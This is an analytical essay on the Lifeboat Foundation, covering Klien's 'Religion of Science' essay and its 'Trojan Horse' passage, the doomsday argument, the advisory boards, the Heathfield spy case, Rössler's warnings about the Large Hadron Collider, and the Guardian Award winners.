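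It is reasonable to assume that colonies would fail independently in an accident with a virus, but not in a war between them or a fault in software they all run. The assumption is weakest for a hostile superhuman AI, which could follow people into space. Yudkowsky raised the AI problem on the same day that Dickey posted the home page. He wrote that lifeboats did not help with "getting to terms with transhuman intelligence," though they might let a small crew survive military nanotechnology or engineered viruses. He had wished for something similar but thought it would cost an enormous amount and improve the odds only slightly. He thought it would make sense only if annual funding for reaching the Singularity directly rose to around $10 billion.

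A bunker would give some of the same separation at a lower cost, and the FAQ also supports bunkers on Earth. But it rejects a deep-sea colony because grey goo could reach it, which is equally true of a bunker.

The foundation also thought colonies would be freer. Its FAQ says that living with six million times as much security would be unpleasant. In *Ark I*, the foundation's report on its proposed colony, Dickey, Doehring and Globus expected privacy on Earth to shrink as individuals gained more powerful weapons. But Klien's arks were supposed to be safe partly because officials could watch a small number of people in a confined space, so it is not clear that colonists would have more privacy.

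### "Religion of Science"

Klien gave his fullest account of the danger in "Religion of Science," an essay published on August 13, 2007, on Atlas Shrugs, the blog of the anti-Islam activist Pamela Geller. He described faith in science as a religion that would soon be able to commit "mass human sacrifice." He attributed this to Kurzweil's Law of Accelerating Returns, the claim that each generation of technology speeds up the next. Klien wrote that no alien civilization had survived this religion. He called for self-sustaining colonies "in space and elsewhere" so that at least some people would survive.

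Klien had made the complaint about faith before. In 2002 he told Space N Stuff that few people worried about advanced technology because non-scientists did not see the dangers, while "those who worship at the altar of science" expected future advances to solve every problem. This complaint about complacency is plausible, but his claim about aliens goes much further. Astronomers have detected no alien civilizations, but this could be because intelligent life is rare or very far away. There is no evidence that even one alien civilization existed and then died out, so there is no basis for saying what killed them all.

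Klien also relied on the doomsday argument, which the physicist Brandon Carter originated and Leslie developed. It treats a person's place in the order of human births as evidence about how many humans there will ever be. For example, someone who is roughly the 100 billionth human might think humanity will end after either 200 billion births or 200 trillion, and give the early end a 1% chance. If people should reason as though they were picked at random from everyone who ever lives, any particular place that early is 1,000 times as likely with the smaller total as with the larger one. The odds of the early end then rise from 1:99 to 1,000:99, which is a probability of about 91%.

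Many philosophers reject the argument. One objection is that a person is also more likely to exist at all if more people ever live. The larger future has 1,000 times as many people, which exactly cancels the update and returns the estimate to 1%.

Even if the argument works, it cannot show that science would cause human extinction, because birth order carries no information about causes. If the initial 1% risk consisted of 0.5% for technology and 0.5% for asteroids, volcanoes and everything else, each half would rise to about 45.5%, and technology would still account for half the risk. The total number of people ever born could also stay small without extinction if people stopped aging and had very few children. Klien would presumably welcome an end to aging, since he told the website I Am Transhuman that "a world with aging is unacceptable to me."

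Klien concluded from the doomsday argument that Earth must have the most advanced civilization humanity can know about. He presumably reasoned that more advanced civilizations would have far larger populations, so a randomly chosen observer would probably belong to one of them. At most, this would show that such populations are rare, and they may never have arisen. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the colonies, because a successful ark whose passengers' descendants spread across other planets would lead to the kind of enormous human population that the argument implies is improbable.

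### The "Trojan Horse" passage and the 2011 dispute

In the essay's best-known passage, Klien says he built the foundation around "a Trojan Horse meme" that wraps its goals in the ideas of the Religion of Science. His example is the opening of the mission statement, with its promise of "encouraging scientific advancements." He hoped this would bring in enough resources to save some people.

In March 2011, a link to an article criticizing this passage started an argument on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in rationality and AI risk. Commenters attributed the article to Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher. It was almost certainly "The Lifeboat Foundation: A stealth attack on scientists?" An April 2013 copy of Wikipedia's article on the foundation lists that title as a page of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank, but names no author. The title closely fits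 the accusation, but Loosemore's authorship of that page is an inference.

As one commenter summarized it, the article accused Klien of using the foundation to further a neoconservative agenda. It also called the foundation "spectacularly ineffectual," saying that a few people sometimes argued on its discussion list and nothing seemed to happen on its boards. According to the article, the foundation had only ever raised money and given Klien a high profile.

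The replies were divided. One reader lost confidence in the article when it called the Southern Poverty Law Center the "gold standard" for classifying hate groups, but another answered that the remaining evidence was enough. Someone complained that the link's wording confused Klien with his foundation, and someone else pointed out that he was its founder and president and that the article criticized the foundation separately. Another commenter worried about effectiveness, not secret motives, and doubted that the melodramatic tone of Klien's essay would attract useful allies.

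One commenter doubted that Klien had written the Trojan Horse passage. The commenter had found a 2007 article on Geller's blog in which Klien discussed the Religion of Science without mentioning Trojan horses, and wondered whether Geller had altered Klien's text. The commenter also thought it odd to advertise a deception in public and leave it online for years.

Klien probably did write the passage. Its usual source is a copy of the blog post archived on January 27, 2008, three years before the dispute, so nobody added it in response to the criticism. The theme also matches his 2002 interview. The mission statement is weak further evidence. Wikipedia's 2006 article on the foundation gives the statement almost exactly as the FAQ does, but without the words "encouraging scientific advancements." If the foundation added them between then and August 2007, Klien was describing a recent decision.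 However, Wikipedia's editors may have cut the phrase because it was promotional, and none of this rules out an alteration by Geller before January 2008. Klien could have settled the matter, but he has no known public reply.

The charge of a stealth attack on scientists is much weaker. Klien wanted faster work on vaccines and nanotechnological defenses, and his arks could not function without advanced science. The mission statement also did little to hide his concerns, since the sentence that encourages science goes on to warn about misuse. Donors still had some reason to feel misled, because someone who gave money to encourage science might have chosen differently on learning that the founder regarded that phrase as a coating.

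The charge of ineffectiveness had more support, including from inside the foundation. In an undated post on Beliefnet, Harry J. Bentham, a member of its futurist advisory board, responded to a blog post that urged members to quit over Klien's ties to Geller and over "fear-mongering" about AI. Bentham objected strongly to Geller's membership and wrote that the foundation "hasn't actually produced any useful research." But he had made some useful contacts through it and decided not to leave yet.

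## The advisory boards, the blog, the Guardian Award and outside opinion

Bentham was one of more than 3,000 people on the foundation's advisory boards, which are the most visible thing it has built. Each board lists people who have agreed to be named as advisers on a particular subject. A separate, small board of directors governs the foundation.

### How the boards work

Klien has recruited advisers by email. Those who accept get a public biography on the foundation's website and a place on one or more boards, which cover far more than technology. According to SourceWatch, a wiki about advocacy groups, the boards in July 2013 included a Sustainability Board, a Human-Nonhuman Relationship Board and a Religion/Spirituality Board, which looked for "common survival strategies." Joining a board does not seem to involve any regular duties.

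The boards have grown quickly. Cohen (2010) estimated in *Spies Like Us—Or Not*, a July 2010 news item in the *Nonprofit Quarterly*, that they held well over 400 names. An undated press release put membership at 1,600, and Klien's biography on the Lifeboat Foundation's website now gives more than 3,000. That is an average of about 160 new names a year since 2010.

The foundation presents this size as an advantage. It wrote in the press release that most advisory boards are "too small to do more than provide some advice," while its own form a think tank of philosophers, biologists, AI researchers, lawyers and others. But a think tank's members have to work together, and there is little public sign of that. The foundation's general mailing list, meant to let members of all the boards talk to each other, held only 40 conversations by the end of November 2025. The latest 30 go back to July 2019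 and contain 86 messages, and 16 of them drew no reply. One member started 11 of the 30, mostly to share articles and magazine issues. Other members advertised a cryonics webinar, a longevity summit and a new book. The two longest threads, with 22 and 15 messages, were both about AI.

Eighty-six messages in more than six years are very few for a group of this size, though many boards also have their own mailing lists, so there may be more discussion elsewhere. A few advisers have done real work for the foundation, including the three who wrote the AIShield report.

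The biography lists five Nobel laureates among the advisers: the writer Wole Soyinka, the biologist Richard Roberts, and the economists Daniel Kahneman, Clive Granger and Eric Maskin. Kahneman and Granger have died and now appear on a memorial board. Wikipedia's 2006 article on the foundation also listed the physicist Frank Wilczek, and it is unclear why he is not among the five. Kahneman's research on how people misjudge risks was relevant to the foundation's mission, but a Nobel Prize in literature or economics does not qualify someone to assess a plan for stopping nanomachines.

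### Aaronson's refusal

In October 2005 Klien invited Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who works on quantum computing, to join the scientific advisory board. Aaronson wrote in *Missing the boat* (2005) that he was honored and surprised, but he declined for three reasons.

Aaronson distrusted predictions about specific future technologies, especially "the sort of thing that a science fiction writer would imagine," and considered the risk from grey goo small. He also doubted that anyone could tell which protective measures would work against such unlikely events. He gave the example of a space ark that reveals humanity to hostile aliens, whose warships could be destroyed only with the grey goo that people had outlawed for safety. He did not think this likely, but he had no idea whether it was more or less likely than the foundation's scenarios. His third reason was that climate change,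 the loss of forests and fresh water, and nuclear proliferation were more pressing.

The argument about protective measures is the most interesting because it applies to so much of what the foundation proposed. It works well against an ark, which has no use until a catastrophe happens. It is weaker against faster vaccine development, which would save lives in ordinary epidemics even if nobody engineered a plague. It is not a reason to do nothing, since inaction could equally have bad effects nobody foresees.

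One reader objected to the third reason, saying that an ark would presumably protect people against climate change and nuclear war too. Aaronson replied that building a working ark was itself improbable, citing the failure of Biosphere 2, a sealed habitat in Arizona, and the lack of interest in a permanent settlement in Antarctica, which would be far easier than one in space. He has been right so far, since nobody has built an ark.

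### Heathfield and Geller

On June 27, 2010, the FBI arrested a group of Russian agents who had been living under cover in the United States. Donald Heathfield of Cambridge, Massachusetts, is the only one of them known to have been a Lifeboat adviser. His real name was Andrei Bezrukov, according to The Moscow Times' *Returned Spies Look to Change Identities*.

Heathfield's biography on the foundation's website credited him with inventing "Future Map," a continuously updated picture of events an organization could expect. The foundation had apparently deleted the page by the time Cohen wrote about the case in July. Cohen joked that if this was how Russia planned to infiltrate typical American society, there might not be much to fear.

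The case is embarrassing, but it is weak evidence of careless vetting. Bezrukov was a professional with a false identity, and the FBI had been watching the network for more than a decade without exposing it. A small charity could not have been expected to catch him. The case does show that a biography on the site does not prove who someone is. The biography also gave Bezrukov a free credential while he was selling forecasting software under a false name.

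A forum writer who had studied the foundation's tax filings later complained that in December 2010 it had associated itself with a woman accused of embezzlement, and asked whether anyone there had searched for her name first. The writer could not tell whether she was an employee or another honorary member.

Pamela Geller's listing was different because Klien knew who she was. Her blog had published his 2007 essay. Bentham wrote in his protest on Beliefnet that it might be necessary to call on Klien to remove her to protect the foundation's credibility and its members' reputations. He argued that people who denounce Islam as a threat to civilization cannot help steer humanity away from disaster.

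Bentham did not object to political differences in themselves. He also had slight differences with two other futurist groups, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies and Humanity+, and saw no reason to leave them. He thought the Lifeboat Foundation was entitled to its views too, so he stayed. It is unclear whether Klien replied or whether Geller is still an adviser.

Bentham therefore remained on a board of an organization that, in his own words, had "little" value. Anyone who read the list of advisers as a list of supporters would have counted him as one. A listing normally shows only that a person once accepted an invitation, not that they endorse the shields, Klien or the other advisers.

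### The blog and Otto Rössler

The foundation's blog is a busy news feed for futurists. It has many contributors, some of them advisers, and reposts large numbers of news stories. One category runs to more than 550 pages. A reader cannot assume that the foundation has checked or agrees with any particular post.

Its best-known controversial contributor was Otto Rössler, a German biochemist and chaos theorist who warned that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, could destroy the Earth. Under some speculative theories with extra dimensions of space, the collider could make microscopic black holes. Most physicists expect such black holes to evaporate almost instantly through Hawking radiation. Rössler argued that they would not, and that one slow enough for gravity to trap it inside the Earth could grow until it consumed the planet.

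Physicists had an answer that does not depend on Hawking radiation existing. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been hitting the Earth for billions of years, and some of these collisions are more violent than the collider's. The collider was designed to collide protons head-on with a total energy of 14 TeV (trillion electron volts). A cosmic ray hits a proton that is nearly at rest, so much of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward. To match the collider, it needs an energy of about E = s/2m, where s is the square of the collision energy and m is the proton's mass expressed as energy, about 0.00094 TeV. This gives 14² / (2 × 0.00094), or roughly 100,000 TeV. Physicists have detected cosmic rays with more than a thousand times that energy.

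This argument has a gap. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving at nearly the speed of light, and if it had no electric charge it could pass straight through the Earth. Some of those made at the collider might be slow enough to stay. Physicists therefore also looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are so dense that they would stop even the fast ones. Cosmic rays hit these stars too, and if the collisions made dangerous black holes, the very old white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers observe should have been destroyed long ago. This is much better evidence than the Earth's survival since the collider started, which covers only a few years and could not rule out a black hole that grows slowly.

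The foundation had a reason to host the debate, since by 2006 it was already planning a program on particle accelerator accidents, and a group concerned with existential risk should be willing to hear an unpopular warning. But publishing Rössler may lead readers to mistake a rejected argument for an open question, so it matters whether critics could reply on the same site.

The forum writer who had complained about vetting said that Rössler and another contributor matched many of the items on a checklist for spotting cranks. The writer had stopped following the blog because the foundation "began removing my comments." The writer's example was a post by the other contributor, on economics and evolution, so this is not evidence that the foundation deleted replies to Rössler. It is also one person's account, and the foundation has no known response to it. If the account is accurate, the deletions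 were a worse mistake than publishing Rössler, because open criticism was the main protection readers of such a loosely edited blog could have had.

### The Guardian Award

The foundation also attaches well-known names to its work through the Guardian Award, an annual honor for a respected scientist or public figure who has warned of future dangers and encouraged measures to prevent them. Board members can nominate candidates, but it is unclear who makes the final choice. The announcements for 2023 to 2025 mention no prize money. Recipients include:

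| Year | Recipient |
|---|---|
| 2004 | Martin Rees, astronomer |
| 2005 | Ray Kurzweil, futurist |
| 2006 | Robert Freitas, nanotechnology researcher, and Bill Joy, computer scientist |
| 2007 | James Martin, philanthropist |
| 2008 | Stephen Hawking, physicist |
| 2011 | Richard Branson, founder of Virgin |
| 2014 | Elon Musk, head of SpaceX |
| 2015 | Bill Gates, co-founder of Microsoft |
| 2018 | Jeff Bezos, founder of Amazon |
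| 2020 | David Brin, science fiction writer |
| 2021 | Martine Rothblatt, entrepreneur |
| 2022 | Jerome Glenn, futurist, and Volodymyr Zelenskyy, president of Ukraine |
| 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, AI researchers |
| 2024 | Steve Mann, inventor, and Jennifer Doudna, biochemist |
| 2025 | Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher |

Some of these choices fit the criteria very well. The Lifeboat Foundation's *2004 Guardian Award* went to Rees after he wrote *Our Final Hour*, a book about how terrorism, error and environmental disaster could threaten humanity. The foundation honored Martin for the work of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (Lifeboat Foundation, 2007), which did the kind of research that the foundation's own boards did not. It cited Hawking's warnings that it was unsafe for all of humanity to live on one planet (Lifeboat Foundation, 2009).

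Other choices stretch the award's criteria. The Lifeboat Foundation's *2011 Guardian Award* recognized Branson for creating Virgin Galactic, a $25 million environmental prize, a green investment fund and a charity. None of these is a warning, though they may be good works, and suborbital flights for paying passengers do little for human survival. Zelenskyy won for defending against "country existential risks." Russia's invasion did threaten Ukraine's existence, but the foundation usually concerns itself with the survival of humanity, and almost any wartime leader could qualify under that phrase.

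The foundation has also honored its own supporters. Freitas was on its scientific advisory board when he won, as the Lifeboat Foundation's *2006 Guardian Award Winners Develop Defenses Against Harmful Nanotechnology and Biotechnology* stated. Kurzweil was on the same board by October 2005. The Lifeboat Foundation's *2020 Guardian Award* cited Brin's "ongoing support of the Lifeboat Foundation" among its reasons. Rothblatt was the 500th person to join the boards, had written for the blog and, according to the Lifeboat Foundation, had "generously supported" its goal. These ties make the award less useful as an independent judgment, although the foundation did not hide them and donors and advisers can deserve awards.

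AI has become a much more common reason for winning the award. The Lifeboat Foundation honored Musk and Gates (Lifeboat Foundation, 2016) partly for their warnings about AI, but it also praised other work, such as Musk's electric cars and Gates's fight against infectious disease. AI was the main reason in 2023. In its *2023 Guardian Award*, the foundation said that Hinton and Sutskever had both taken "personal financial hits" over AI safety. Hinton had left Google that May to speak freely about the risks. Sutskever had been on the OpenAI board that briefly fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, though the foundation described Sutskever's safety motive only as a rumor.

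Lifeboat Foundation (2025) chose Yampolskiy and credited him with coining the term "AI safety" in 2011. It stressed his view that AI would have a major impact within two years, much sooner than the 2035 date in its old FAQ.

A foundation can name a famous person as its winner without that person's agreement, so the list of Guardian Award winners shows only whom the Lifeboat Foundation admires. Glenn is an exception, because the organization he leads, the Millennium Project, announced the honor itself. Its *Lifeboat Foundation Guardian Award 2022 shared by Glenn and Zelenskyy* (2023) linked the award to the Millennium Project's call for a United Nations office to coordinate research on preventing human extinction. The announcement is not evidence that Zelenskyy accepted his share of the award.

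The foundation has sometimes implied that the award carries more weight than it does. The Lifeboat Foundation's *2024 Guardian Award Winners bring Sousveillance and Ethical Gene Editing to Humanity* noted that Hinton had won a Nobel Prize within a year of winning "our prestigious award." His Nobel was for research on neural networks from decades earlier. The foundation also tied Mann's award to its SecurityPreserver program, which aims to identify terrorists through surveillance and "sousveillance," Mann's term for monitoring by ordinary citizens.

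### Usefulness and prestige

People on an existential risk forum briefly discussed whether all these names do any good. One complained that the foundation kept appearing on lists of nonprofits in the field although it didn't appear to be doing anything useful, and asked what it did besides collecting people for its "endless 'boards'" and listing their publications. Someone replied that it seemed to be trying to raise the prestige of work on existential risk, and recalled that some respected people were on the boards, but was unsure what to conclude from that.

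The critic answered that some of the foundation's associations were ridiculous and would not help anyone's prestige. The critic explained the famous names by saying that joining a board requires nothing from the adviser or the foundation, and that each good name attracts donations and more names. The compiler of one such list agreed to revise it and added that nobody they knew of recommended donating to the foundation.

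This explanation fits what is known about recruitment. Aaronson named Kurzweil among the notable people already on the board he was invited to join. The University of Gothenburg's *Christian Munthe joins the scientific advisory board of The Lifeboat Foundation* announced that one of the university's philosophers had been invited, and named the philosophers Peter Singer, Arthur Caplan and J.J.C. Smart as fellow members. An academic who sees those names could reasonably assume that these people had looked into the organization, but each of them may have assumed the same about the others. Joining can have drawbacks, though, as Bentham's worry about sharing a list with Geller shows.

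In the foundation's early years, few academics discussed human extinction as a practical problem, and a list with several Nobel laureates on it might have made the subject look more respectable. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2002 paper did much to define the field, also lent his name, as did Jaan Tallinn, who gave money too. But the foundation's public image could just as easily have made the subject look less respectable. The first person to comment on Aaronson's post asked whether Klien's invitation was a prank, and the *Boston Herald* called the foundation "bizarre" in its coverage of the spy case.

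A few forum comments can't represent the whole field, and no one has measured how the foundation affected the field's reputation. Its contribution to research is easier to compare with that of other organizations. Accounts of how existential risk became an academic subject usually begin with Bostrom's paper and continue with the Future of Humanity Institute, founded in 2005, and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, founded in 2012. Those centers paid people to research the subject and publish their results. The Lifeboat Foundation started before either center and signed up far more people, but it mostly just asked them for permission to list their names.
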